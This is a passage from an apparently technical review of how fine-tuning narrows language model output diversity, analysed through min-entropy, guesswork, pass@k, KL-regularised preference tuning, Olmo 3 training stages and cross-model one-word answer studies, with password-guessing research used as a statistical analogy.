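| Min-entropy | ∞ | 0.927 | 0.936 |
| Collision entropy | 2 | 0.962 | 0.963 |
| Shannon entropy | 1 | 0.997 | 0.990 |
| Richness (log of the number of different words) | 0 | 1.035 | 1.022 |

Between the first and last turning points, the model used fewer distinct words but relied less on its most common one. At a training temperature of 1, the first 13,000 words from the ninth generation contained 24% fewer distinct words than the original model's, while collision entropy was 0.91 bits higher. In longer texts, of roughly 50,000 to 70,000 words, the ninth generation used 43% fewer distinct words, and collision entropy was 0.94 bits higher.

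The gain came from a few very common words. The share of "the" fell from 4.9% to 1.8%, and the original model's ten most common words accounted for the entire drop in collision probability. After Srivastava removed the 50 most common words, all four measures fell. The text was also worse by one automatic test. The final model predicted a Jane Austen novel less well, with 3.8 times the original model's perplexity.

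Standard metrics barely reflected the loss of diversity. At a training temperature of 1, distinct-2, distinct-3 and self-BLEU each changed by no more than 0.024, and none moved in the same direction in all five runs. Distinct-1 fell over the full texts, but the share of distinct words within 100-word windows rose from 0.75 to 0.84.

The exact temperatures are specific to this setup, but the pattern is fairly robust. Min-entropy turned before richness in 12 of 13 ways of measuring the texts, and all four measures kept their order in nine. But the result depended on the unit. For three-word phrases at a training temperature of 1, min-entropy fell by 0.83 bits because the model repeated certain phrases. Training on human text also reduced the number of words and raised min-entropy while the model's predictions improved, so the pattern does not indicate damage.

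When researchers compare base and tuned models, default settings can reverse the measured change in collision entropy. The instruction-tuned version of a small Qwen model penalises repeated words by default, and the base version doesn't. In one test with the penalty on, the tuned model lost 59% of its different words over nine generations, but collision entropy rose by 0.47 bits. With the penalty off, collision entropy fell by 1.18 bits.

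### Ordered guesses and repeated draws

People who want a particular answer from a model usually sample repeatedly until it appears. This can take far longer than working down a list of answers ordered from most to least probable. An answer with rank i and probability pᵢ has guess number i on the list, while independent sampling takes an average of 1/pᵢ draws to produce it. The guess number is never larger than this average, because the first i answers each have a probability of at least pᵢ and their sum can't exceed 1, so i · pᵢ ≤ 1.

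Reaching a rare answer can take far more samples than guesses. Suppose a model's top two answers have probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, the third has probability 0.001, and all the others are rarer. A guesser who tries answers from most to least likely reaches the third answer in 3 guesses, but sampling takes 1,000 draws on average. There is a 37% chance that 1,000 draws all miss it.

If the hidden answer is drawn from the model, the average number of further draws needed to match it is Σ pᵢ · (1/pᵢ) = N, the number of possible answers, whatever the shape of the distribution. For A this is 1,025, compared with a mean guesswork of 257. Drawing from the model and guessing in order of probability succeed about equally often when few attempts are made. Against A, ten ordered guesses succeed 50.4% of the time and ten draws succeed 50.2% of the time. A 75% success rate takes 513 ordered guesses or about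 1,420 draws, because about half of the draws give the common answer and some of the others repeat rare answers.

In *Why Botnets Work* (2018), Salamatian, Huleihel and colleagues studied this problem for attackers whose many computers can't coordinate their guesses. Guesses drawn from the true password distribution work well at first but rarely include uncommon passwords. The average number of draws is lowest when the attacker picks each password in proportion to the square root of its probability. On the 10,000 most common passwords in a sample from an Adobe leak, this reduced the average from about 10,000 draws to about 6,600. For A it would reduce the average from 1,025 to 545, which is the Hill number of order 1/2. Sampling at a temperature of 2 would have the same effect if temperature applied to whole answers instead of tokens.

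In *Search-based Ordered Password Generation of Autoregressive Neural Networks*, Jin, Ye and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT model on RockYou passwords and used it to compare the two strategies. One strategy sampled from the model at random, and the other searched for passwords in roughly descending order of probability. The goal was to find test-set passwords that were not in the training data.

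| Share of test passwords found | Ordered guesses | Random draws | Different passwords among the draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40% | 0.59 million | 1.08 million | 0.70 million |
| 9.19% | 4.9 million | 45.1 million | 19.7 million |
| 14.02% | 9.2 million | 96.7 million | 38.5 million |

At the highest coverage, random drawing would still require trying about four times as many passwords as the ordered search, even with duplicates removed. The hidden passwords came from people, so the model's order only approximated the ideal one.

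### What this means for pass@k

For a single problem, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent draws from the model is correct. It equals 1 − (1 − c)^k, where c is the total probability of correct answers. Researchers usually estimate it by drawing n samples and calculating the chance that k of them, picked at random, include a correct answer. A model can do well on pass@k with no diversity by always giving the same correct answer.

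The growth of pass@k with k is a better indicator of diversity than a single score. Suppose two models each score 50% on a pair of problems with one attempt per problem. One always solves the first problem and never the second, so its score stays at 50% for any k. The other solves each problem half the time and reaches 99.9% with ten attempts per problem.

Pass@k can fall even when a correct answer keeps its place on a list of answers ordered by probability. In a made-up example, a model gives one wrong answer with probability 0.5 and the only correct answer with probability 0.2, and its other answers are all rarer. After tuning, the wrong answer has probability 0.95 and the correct one 0.04. Pass@10 falls from 89% to 34%, but the correct answer is still the second most probable, so someone who could make the model list different answers in order would find it on the second try both times.

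This advantage depends on there being few correct answers. If a model has 100 wrong answers with probability 0.005 each and 500 correct ones with probability 0.001 each, a random draw is correct half the time, but a guesser who tries the most probable answers first makes 100 wrong guesses before reaching a correct one. Guessing in order of probability is the best way to predict what the model will produce, but not necessarily the best way to find a correct answer. For long programs and proofs, the answer classes are also hard to list in order of probability, so pass@k is usually closer to how people use a model.

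### Tests of which metrics work

In *Generation space size*, Yu, Jabbar and colleagues (2025) tested whether metrics track how many answers a prompt allows. Their benchmark contains 9,300 pairs of prompts in which one clearly allows more answers than the other, such as "Name a land animal" and "What is the fastest land animal?" A metric is right about a pair if it gives the broader prompt the higher score. The test checks only the order within each pair, not whether a metric recovers the actual number of answers.

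Two variants of EigenScore did best, with an average accuracy of about 64 to 65% across five instruction-tuned models. EigenScore measures how widely a set of embeddings spreads in all directions, using the logarithm of the determinant of their covariance matrix. A measure of shared wording reached 59% and semantic entropy 52%, while perplexity and average token entropy were at chance, 50%. The main comparison didn't include distinct-n, self-BLEU, the Vendi Score or any guessing metric.

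A low score can come from the model or the sample size rather than a flaw in the metric. The test assumes that a model's answers vary roughly as much as the prompt allows, and diversity collapse breaks that assumption. If a tuned model always names the same animal, a correct measure of its output should show almost no variety, however broad the prompt is. The smallest Qwen3 model also scored higher than the largest on seven of the eight metrics, so the results depend on the model as well as the metric. The sample size is another likely problem, because ten outputs per prompt put a low ceiling on any metric that counts classes, including guessing metrics.

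Token entropy may still be informative within one kind of model, whether base or tuned. Cheng and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on four tasks, with 100 prompts per task and 100 outputs per prompt. In their statistical model, which controlled for length, task and model family, an increase of one standard deviation in average entropy per token raised the log-odds of mean embedding distance by 0.69 for base models (roughly doubling the odds) and by 2.01 for tuned ones (raising the odds about sevenfold).

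Token entropy is therefore more sensitive to differences in meaning in tuned models than in base models. Much of a base model's entropy may come from variation in wording or from irrelevant continuations, though the study didn't establish a cause. Differences in token entropy between a base model and its tuned version are harder to interpret, because a bit of entropy doesn't correspond to the same variety of meaning in both.

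### A metric that learns from earlier outputs

The metric from Khoriaty and colleagues relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up patterns from its prompt. They show a base model several outputs one after another and record how surprising each one is, in bits, given those before it. If the outputs share a theme or a template, the surprise falls as the base model reads more of them. They average over random orderings and take the surprise at the last output, divided by that output's length. Random noise would score highly, so they multiply the result by a coherence term that is small when the outputs are implausible on their own.

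The base model resembles a guesser who starts with no list and learns from earlier outputs, much as a password-guessing program learns from leaked passwords. If the base model gives the next output a probability of r after reading the others, a guesser who works down the model's ranking will reach that output within 1/r guesses, because i · pᵢ ≤ 1. The surprise, lg(1/r), is therefore an upper limit on the logarithm of the guess number. For example, a 100-byte text with a surprise of 0.5 bits per byte would take at most 2^50 guesses. This limit applies to guessing the exact string and uses the raw surprise. The final score also includes the coherence term, so readers can't convert it into guesses.

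With the best cutoff, the guessing score separated varied sets of human-written responses from repetitive ones 84.6% of the time on its best task in the 2020 benchmark, compared with 89.7% for sentence embeddings and 74.6% for distinct-n. On two other tasks in the benchmark, distinct-n did slightly better than the guessing score. The guessing score did fall at every stage of OLMo-2's tuning, from 0.48 for the base model to 0.28 for the final one on one set of prompts.

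The result also depends on which model scores the text. In a test with artificial examples, Qwen2.5-3B gave a higher score to scrambled text built from several templates (0.29) than to coherent text of the same kind (0.19), the opposite of the intended ranking. GPT-2, an older and weaker model, ranked them correctly.

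## How tuning reshapes the distribution, stage by stage

The score from Khoriaty and colleagues fell at every stage of OLMo-2's tuning, but the drop alone doesn't show how each stage changed the distribution. SFT trains a model to imitate example answers, so the diversity of its output depends on how varied those examples are. For preference tuning, a short derivation shows how the probability of every answer should change.

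### The target of preference tuning

Preference tuning gives each answer y a reward r(y), which is higher for answers that people prefer. If training did nothing but raise the average reward, the ideal model would give the highest-scoring answer every time. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(π(y)/p(y)) over the new model's answers, where p is an answer's starting probability and π its new one. Training looks for the π that maximises

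Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · ln(π(y)/p(y))

The number β sets the strength of the penalty, and a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the solution step by step:

1. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so add the term λ · (Σ π(y) − 1), where λ is a constant to solve for later.
2. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(y) is zero, so r(y) − β · (ln(π(y)/p(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.
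3. Rearranging gives ln π(y) = ln p(y) + r(y)/β + c, where c is the same for every answer.
4. Taking exponentials gives π(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

The constant cancels when we compare two answers, a and b:

ln(π(a)/π(b)) = ln(p(a)/p(b)) + (r(a) − r(b))/β

Tuning therefore shifts the log ratio of any two answers by their difference in reward, divided by β. DPO has the same target.

Suppose a model can take five approaches to a problem, with these starting probabilities and rewards:

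| Approach | Reward | Before tuning | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.093 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.074 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.083 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.055 | 0.005 |
| Min-entropy, in bits | | 1.74 | 1.15 | 0.28 |
| Guesses for 90% success | | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Before tuning, the first approach is 1.2 times as likely as the second. Tuning raises this ratio to 2.0 at β = 1 and 8.9 at β = 0.25. The min-entropy falls at both settings, but the number of guesses needed for 90% success changes only at β = 0.25, so a study that reported only the number of guesses could miss the milder narrowing at β = 1.

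Preference tuning can spread the probability more evenly when it mildly favours a rare answer. If the fifth approach earns a reward of 1 and the others earn nothing, then at β = 1 the top probability falls from 0.30 to 0.26 and the min-entropy rises to 1.97 bits. At β = 0.25, the same reward has a stronger effect. The fifth approach becomes the most likely answer, with 86% of the probability, and the min-entropy drops to 0.22 bits.

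*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that this optimum is unique and that every answer the starting model could give keeps some probability. It concludes that the penalty prevents collapse, which is true only in a narrow sense. All five approaches remain possible, so the work-factor curve still ends at lg 5, or 2.3 bits. But at β = 0.25 the last two share about 1.3% of the probability, and few users would ever see them.

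### Why the target often has a single peak

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that collapse can happen even when training works perfectly, because common settings specify a target distribution with a single peak. One reason is that β is often small. At β = 0.001, a reward gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds between two answers by e^10, or about 22,000. A scoring model trained on human comparisons rarely gives two good answers exactly the same score, so a tiny and possibly meaningless difference can determine which one the tuned model still produces.

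Exactly equal rewards cause a different problem. When software scores every correct answer 1 and every wrong answer 0, the probabilities of the correct answers keep the ratios they had before tuning, whatever the value of β. In the example, approaches 2 and 3 have equal rewards, and the ratio of their probabilities is 1.25 to 1 in every column. If the starting model strongly favours one correct answer, the tuned model will too, and weakening the penalty won't change that.

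Perfect training on pass/fail rewards therefore leaves the valid-only guessing curve unchanged, while the curve over all outputs moves towards it as wrong answers disappear. Any narrowing among correct answers must come from another source, such as the SFT examples, a reward that isn't purely pass/fail, or training that misses its target.

GX-Chen and colleagues found that the target distribution tends to be concentrated when β is small or rewards are equal, whichever direction of the KL penalty is used. Researchers have often blamed the direction. KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, and people commonly expect one order to favour a single peak and the other to cover several. GX-Chen and colleagues instead adjust the rewards. If good answer b is less probable than good answer a and has the same reward, adding a bonus of β · ln(p(a)/p(b)) to b's reward makes the two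 equally likely. For approaches 2 and 3 at β = 0.25, that bonus is 0.056. In their experiments, a method built on this idea improved both quality and variety in language models and in models that design molecules.

Real models may also be unable to reach the target. A neural network can represent only some distributions, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines which of these training will choose when rewards are pass/fail. The preferred distribution is the one with the lowest value of

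KL distance from the starting model − (share of valid answers)/β

Suppose a network can represent two distributions. One is varied, 97% valid and at a distance of 1 from the starting model. The other repeats a single answer, is 99% valid and lies at a distance of 5. The repetitive one scores higher whenever 0.02/β exceeds 4, or β is below 0.005. With a weak enough penalty, even a small gain in validity outweighs a large loss of variety. The paper offers this as a qualitative prediction and doesn't estimate the β at which a particular language model would collapse.

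Some developers drop the KL penalty. The ideal model then puts all its probability on the answers with the highest reward, and the objective doesn't determine how to divide it among ties. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward itself creates the pressure to collapse, and that the KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful adjustment. If so, removing the penalty should worsen the collapse, but one stage of Olmo 3's training had no KL penalty, and the results were mixed.

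### When raters prefer familiar text

The derivation takes the rewards as given, but people's judgements may already favour common answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and to trust text that is easy to process. If raters behave this way, they will prefer the more conventional of two equally good answers.

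The team models the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α · ln p(y)

where r_true is the answer's real quality, p(y) is its probability under the base model, and α is the strength of the bias. (The paper's version also has a noise term.) Putting this reward into the earlier solution gives

π(y) ∝ p(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes the power γ greater than 1. When several answers have the same true quality, the bias favours the one that was already most likely under the base model. In the five-approach example with all true rewards equal, a γ of 2 raises the top probability from 0.30 to 0.40 and lowers the min-entropy from 1.74 to 1.32 bits. With a γ of 4, the top probability is 0.57 and the min-entropy is 0.81 bits.

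A temperature of 1/γ would produce the same change if temperature applied to whole answers. The answers also keep their original order, so someone with only the base model could still write the ideal list of guesses for the tuned one. Differences in true quality can reorder the list, as happens when only the fifth approach earns a reward.

To look for the bias in real ratings, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and the same correctness score, the more probable answer tended to get a higher helpfulness score. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model as the measure of typicality and 0.65 with another, and values this far from zero would almost never arise by chance.

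The test shows a real association, but it doesn't prove that familiarity caused the higher scores. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and a base model may give clearer writing a higher probability. The team's α values also can't be used directly in the formula for γ, because they were fitted to the log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. We don't yet know how much of the observed narrowing comes from this bias.

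If the bias is real, more preference data won't remove it. Skobelev and colleagues point out that such effects persist as datasets grow, and *Verbalized Sampling* argues that even a perfect scoring model and perfect training would reproduce them.

### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Testing these ideas requires models from every stage of tuning, which the Olmo 3 family includes. In April 2026, Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 Olmo 3 models, each with 7 billion parameters. One was the base model. Three came from the successive stages of training Think, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and three from the stages of training Instruct, which answers directly. The other six, called RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with no SFT or DPO.

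The team gave these models 15 tasks, covering summaries, code, maths, instructions, stories and contested questions. Most tasks had about 500 prompts. Each model answered every prompt 16 times at a temperature of 0.6 with top-p at 0.95, and the researchers removed any written reasoning before measuring the answers. Their main measure was mean embedding distance. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the tasks:

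| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same kinds of training and ended up with about the same variety, but lost it at different stages. Think lost nearly all of it during SFT, which used worked solutions from two other models. Instruct's SFT used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. Its preference tuning then removed much more variety than Think's did. On CRUXEval, which asks models to predict what short programs do, Instruct's DPO stage alone removed 63% of the base model's variety.

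Instruct's SFT started from Think after SFT, not from the base model. Think had already lost most of its variety by then, and Instruct's SFT restored a median of 40% of what Think had lost. Further SFT on broader data can therefore widen a distribution. We still can't conclude from this comparison that the number of sources is the cause, because the two datasets also differ in format and content, and the two SFT stages started from different models.

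Reinforcement learning didn't always narrow the answers either. Think regained a little variety, mainly on code and summaries, although the training had no KL penalty. Instruct lost a little more. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, DPO had increased Instruct's variety, but reinforcement learning then removed variety equal to 37% of the base model's. The researchers suggest that Think had so little variety left that training could only rediscover answers, while Instruct still had some to lose. This fits the results, but they didn't test it.

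The 93% for RL-Zero is less impressive because some of these models changed little in other ways too. Their single-attempt accuracy on GSM8K was between 50% and 61%, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Variety also depended on the kind of reward. Models trained on checks of formatting instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety on average, and those trained on pass/fail tests of code kept 88%. One code version with longer training was an exception, because it raised its single-attempt score on HumanEval from the base model's 1.6% to 66.5% and its outputs were still at least as far apart as the base model's.

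#### More words, fewer meanings

On open-ended tasks, the tuned models' outputs often had more varied wording but less varied content. For story prompts, Think's EAD, the length-adjusted measure of distinct phrases, rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Averaged over all tasks, the Vendi Score of the 16 outputs fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. A guessing curve over exact strings could therefore rise after tuning while a curve over plots or arguments fell.

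The base model's low EAD may partly reflect repetition within single outputs, which is common in base models at low temperatures. The pattern also doesn't hold for every task. On GSM8K, Think's EAD fell from 0.45 to 0.32, so both wording and meaning became more uniform.

#### Turning off the reasoning

The researchers also tested whether writing out the reasoning made Think's answers more alike. They started each reply with an empty reasoning block, which made the model answer directly. On most tasks the variety of answers hardly changed, and accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on GSM8K and 32 on HumanEval. They concluded that training had built the narrowing into the model itself, and that switching to direct answers cannot undo it.

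Their own results for summaries don't fit that conclusion. When Think answered without reasoning, its embedding distance on TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts, rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, it rose from 0.091 to 0.220, compared with 0.279 for the base model. The summaries also got worse. An AI judge preferred Think's news summaries to the reference ones 98% of the time with reasoning, but only 50% of the time without it. Some of the recovered variety may therefore come from mistakes, but the format clearly matters for summaries.

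#### Fewer errors or narrower answers

When the team counted only correct outputs, 83% of the drop in variety remained on IFEval, 38% on MBPP (a set of short Python problems), and less than 10% on HumanEval.

The two code figures are unreliable. The averages in the paper's table imply that 62 to 65% of the drop persisted on MBPP for the finished Think and Instruct models, not 38%. The set of problems also differs between models, because a problem counts towards a model's correct-only average only if the model solved it at least twice. On HumanEval, the paper's pass@k scores show that the base model solved 14% of the problems, or about 23, in 16 attempts each, and its correct-only average is based on even fewer.

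Less varied correct answers can make majority voting less useful. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K by 24 percentage points but Think's by only 0.4. Think was already right about 93% of the time, so it had less room to improve, and its wrong answers were also more likely to match one another.

### What 16 samples can show about guessing

None of these distances and scores converts into a number of guesses, which would require counts of answer classes.

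Even with such counts, 16 samples would be too few to learn much about a single prompt. An answer with a probability of 1% is absent from 85% of sets of 16 samples, and the plug-in min-entropy can't exceed 4 bits. The temperature of 0.6 and the top-p cutoff also suppress rare answers, so the right end of a guessing curve would depend on these settings as much as on the model. Results at a temperature of 1, the recommended setting for the base model, could be quite different.

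Averages over many prompts are much more reliable. With 500 prompts and 16 outputs each, a researcher could use eight outputs per prompt to choose the most common answer class and test that guess on the other eight. This gives 4,000 test outputs, enough for Blocki and Liu's method to put a lower bound on the average one-guess success rate with a margin of about 2 percentage points. The same data could be used to estimate the average collision probability, since each prompt provides 120 pairs of outputs. But eight outputs can supply at most eight guesses, so the method can't measure how hard the model's answers are to guess with more attempts.

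### Fewer choices at each token

Yang, Li and Holtzman look at the narrowing one token at a time. Their branching factor is the effective number of next tokens that a model chooses between:

B = exp(H/N)

Here H is the Shannon entropy of the whole output, in nats, and N is its length in tokens. A model that always chooses between two equally likely tokens has a branching factor of 2. The researchers estimated the branching factor from 50 outputs per prompt, sampled at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9, mostly for base and tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.

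Tuning lowered the branching factor by a factor of 2 to 5 overall. The change was greatest at the start of the output, where the branching factor could fall from 12 to 1.2 (from 3.6 to 0.3 bits per token). Tuning had a larger effect than the model's size, its generation or the amount of information in the prompt.

A low branching factor still allows a huge number of strings. At 1.2 choices per token, a 100-token answer has about 26 bits of entropy, although every version might make the same point. The branching factor is based on Shannon entropy, so it doesn't give the number of guesses needed to find an answer, and it counts differences in wording as much as differences in meaning.

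Base and tuned models both become more predictable as they write, which complicates comparisons between outputs of different lengths. To separate this effect from tuning, the researchers replaced the text a model had written so far with random tokens and let it continue. The branching factor jumped in both kinds of model, then fell again. Models thus seem to narrow their own choices as they write, while tuning mainly lowers the branching factor and makes its early fall steeper.

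#### Borrowed opening words

An experiment by Yang, Li and Holtzman suggests that the narrower ways of answering seen in tuned models already exist in base models. They let the Llama 3 base model with 70 billion parameters write most of each answer. Whenever its top token had a low probability, a much smaller tuned model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, supplied one word. Most of these words came early in the answer, and the base model's branching factor then dropped quickly.

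The researchers conclude that the base model already contains narrow paths and that tuning steers it onto them, often with stock opening words such as "Sure". The experiment supports this, but some of the drop in diversity comes from its design, because the small model takes over exactly where the large one is uncertain and so the large model skips the most open choices.

A base model's answers can be hard to predict even when the opening largely determines what follows. Suppose a base model picks evenly among eight openings, each of which leads to a different answer. Once the opening is known, so is the answer, but before the model starts, the answer has 3 bits of min-entropy. If a tuned model always picks the same opening, the min-entropy is 0 bits. Tuning can therefore remove all diversity from a model's answers just by steering it onto one existing path.

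#### Different stages in different models

Yang, Li and Holtzman also measured the branching factor on a story-writing task after each stage of tuning. In the OLMo-2 model with 7 billion parameters, SFT reduced it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO had the larger effect, reducing it by 25.6%, compared with 14.9% for SFT.

A third set of models, from the open RLHFlow project, allows a comparison between training methods. SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and DPO and a standard form of RLHF each lowered it further, to 2.17. SFT thus removed 0.79 bits per token, and preference tuning removed another 0.12. A version of DPO that repeatedly collects new preferences on the model's latest outputs lowered the branching factor less than these two methods did. For stories, SFT had the larger effect in two of the three cases, and neither the model's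 size nor the training method alone predicts which stage will have the larger effect.

### The gap between models and their training data

Some narrowing happens before any tuning. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, studied OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo, three model families with public training text. They took openings of three to five tokens from that text and compared the next two to four tokens with what the models wrote. They used a measure related to the Vendi Score that is meant to subtract the variety of the openings.

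The models' continuations were less varied than the training text in every test. For OLMo, the training text scored 338.6 and the model scored 297.3 when it sampled from its full distribution, a gap of about 12%. For Pythia and GPT-Neo, the gap was about 8%. Sampling cutoffs widened the gap, and always taking the most probable token widened it much more.

Much of each score must reflect differences between openings rather than the variety of answers to a single prompt. OLMo still scored 218.9 when it always took the most probable token, which gives exactly one continuation for each opening. The fragments are also too short to show whether whole stories or solutions are less varied. The study does show that a base model is an imperfect record of human variety, and that comparing base and tuned models misses any variety already lost in pretraining.

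### Weighing the explanations

The derivation makes preference tuning a plausible cause of collapse, and the DPO stages of Instruct and the larger OLMo-2 model show substantial losses of diversity. But the effect of preference tuning depends on the model it starts from, which has usually already been through SFT. If SFT has left one approach with 95% of the probability, preference tuning has little diversity left to remove. Think's small loss during DPO therefore doesn't show that preference tuning is harmless, and the same training could have a much larger effect on a more varied model.

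SFT accounts for the largest single loss in Think, the smaller OLMo-2 model and the RLHFlow models. Skobelev and colleagues found that SFT can move a model's diversity towards the human level from either direction, so it isn't inherently harmful. The outcome depends on the examples, and Olmo 3's came largely from other tuned models. A model trained on such examples can inherit the effects of the other models' preference tuning, even though SFT itself uses no preference data. Blaming either SFT or preference tuning alone may therefore be too simple. A better test would run SFT on three copies of one base model, using equal numbers of examples from people, one tuned model and many tuned models respectively, then apply the same preference tuning to all three.

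The remaining possibility is that tuning mostly exposes tendencies the base model already had. Pass/fail rewards preserve which correct answers the base model is most likely to give, typicality bias makes those answers even more likely, and a few borrowed words can lead a base model to a narrow range of answers. There is also evidence that tuned models can still produce some of the lost variety. *Verbalized Sampling* recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity in creative writing by prompting tuned models for several answers with their probabilities. Answers in one list can influence each other, though, so this doesn't show that separate conversations would become more varied.

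A direct test of this last account is to guess the tuned model's answers in the base model's order, from most to least probable. If tuning only made the base model's most probable answers more probable, this guess list would succeed about as often as the tuned model's own list. If it did much worse, tuning must have changed which answers are most probable.

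## One-word answers across 105 models

A list of guesses can also come from other models' answers. If most models give the same answer to a question, someone can predict a particular model's answer without ever having used that model. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) comes closest to testing this. Its October 2026 version covers 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only.", and 105 models from more than twenty developers. Each model answered every prompt eight times, in separate conversations, at a requested temperature of 1.

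One-word answers are easy to group into answer classes. Parikh ignored capitalization, merged plurals and spelling variants, and otherwise counted two answers as the same only if they matched exactly.

### Predictable to whom?

The study scores each model by the average surprisal of its answers. An answer's surprisal is −lg q, where q is the share of all the other models' answers to the same prompt that match it. An answer that matches half of the others has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one that matches 95% has a surprisal of 0.07 bits. Parikh adds one to every count, so an answer that no other model gave has a surprisal of about 10 bits instead of infinity. The scores run from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 bits for Microsoft's Phi-4.

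Surprisal also puts an upper limit on the number of guesses needed. An answer with share q is at most 1/q places down the list of the others' answers, so a guesser working through that list from the most common down would typically (by geometric mean) need no more than 2 guesses for Opus 4.5 and 39 for Phi-4.

A model's min-entropy depends only on its own answers, whereas surprisal depends on how well other models' answers predict them. When asked for a cheese, Claude Fable 5 answered "gouda" in all eight runs. Anyone who had seen those runs would guess gouda next time, so the plug-in min-entropy is 0 bits. But gouda is not the most common answer among the other models, so someone who knew only their answers would guess a different cheese first.

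A model with low surprisal must repeat itself often. Its average surprisal under another probability distribution can't be lower than its own Shannon entropy, which is at least its min-entropy. Opus 4.5 must therefore have an average entropy of at most 1 bit per prompt. A model with high surprisal may or may not repeat itself. Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Small 3.2 have similar scores, 2.51 and 2.57 bits, but in eight runs Scout gave an average of 1.5 different answers and Mistral Small gave 3.1.

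To measure how often models repeat themselves, Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, gave 165 models ten one-word tasks in four languages, usually 30 times each, with reasoning switched off. For the median combination of model, task and language, the most common answer made up 71% of the model's answers, which is a min-entropy of about 0.5 bits. In nearly a third of the combinations, the model gave the same answer every time. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 in every run, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. Each model's number is easy to guess from its own earlier answers, but one model's favourite is a poor guess for the others.

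### How often models agree

Models share a favourite answer in many everyday categories. In Parikh's data, oak makes up 95% of answers to "Name a tree", and in 28 of the 96 categories, one answer makes up at least 80% of responses. Even for "Pick a word", models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time.

These shares convert to min-entropies of 0.07 bits for trees, at most 0.32 bits for each of the 28 most concentrated categories, and 1.12 bits for the free choice of a word. In the median category, the top answer has a 58% share, or 0.79 bits. These figures describe an answer from a model picked at random, so they reflect both repetition within each model and agreement between models.

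Small changes to a prompt can greatly change the distribution of answers. "Name a gemstone" produced one of the most even distributions in the study, with diamond at 30%, sapphire at 27%, ruby at 21% and emerald at 14%. When Parikh asked 44 of the models for "a precious stone" instead, diamond made up 88% of the answers, and the min-entropy fell from 1.74 bits to 0.18.

The favourite word also depends on the language of the prompt. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) reports that models asked for any word in 44 languages settled on a favourite in each, but "serendipity" came first only in English. The favourite was "cat" in Japanese and Polish, and "peace" in Hebrew, Arabic and Amharic, so a guesser would need a separate list for each language.

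### The second guess

Models that don't give the most common answer often give the same alternative. Tesla makes up 95% of inventor answers other than Edison, mustard makes up 91% of condiment answers other than ketchup, and mango makes up 77% of fruit answers other than apple. The most common answer has a share of at least 75% in each of these categories, so two guesses would cover at least 98% of answers for inventors and 94% for fruits.

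Gemstones are an example of a category without a dominant first answer. One guess covers 30% of answers, two cover 57%, three cover 78% and four cover 92%. The effective key length rises only from 1.7 to 2.1 bits, so these four stones are nearly as hard to guess as a uniform choice among four.

Asking for something unusual adds variety, but most answers remain easy to guess. When Parikh asked 44 models for "an unusual fruit", the number of different answers rose from 4 to 12. However, 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan, so two guesses would still succeed 78% of the time.

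#### Does a guesser need a separate list for each model?

Password guessers gain little from tailoring their lists to a group of users, at most the factor of 2.2 mentioned earlier for language groups. In the same Yahoo data, a list made for one sex worked only 10 to 15% less well on the other, and Bonneau found that a list made for one English-speaking country worked up to 25% less well on another.

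Parikh's published scorecard gives the share of each model's answers that differ from the panel's most common answer, which allows a similar comparison for the first guess. A guesser who always names that answer would be right for 79% of Opus 4.5's answers, 62% of GPT-4o's and 27% of Phi-4's.

The scorecard also gives the number of different answers per run, which limits how much better a model's own favourite could do. If eight runs contain d different answers, the favourite can appear at most 9 − d times. Knowing each model's favourites would improve the first guess by at most a factor of 1.2 for Opus 4.5, 1.9 for Phi-4 and 2.1 for Llama 4 Scout, the highest limit for any model. The last figure is close to the factor of 2.2 for passwords, although Bonneau tested lists of 1,000 guesses.

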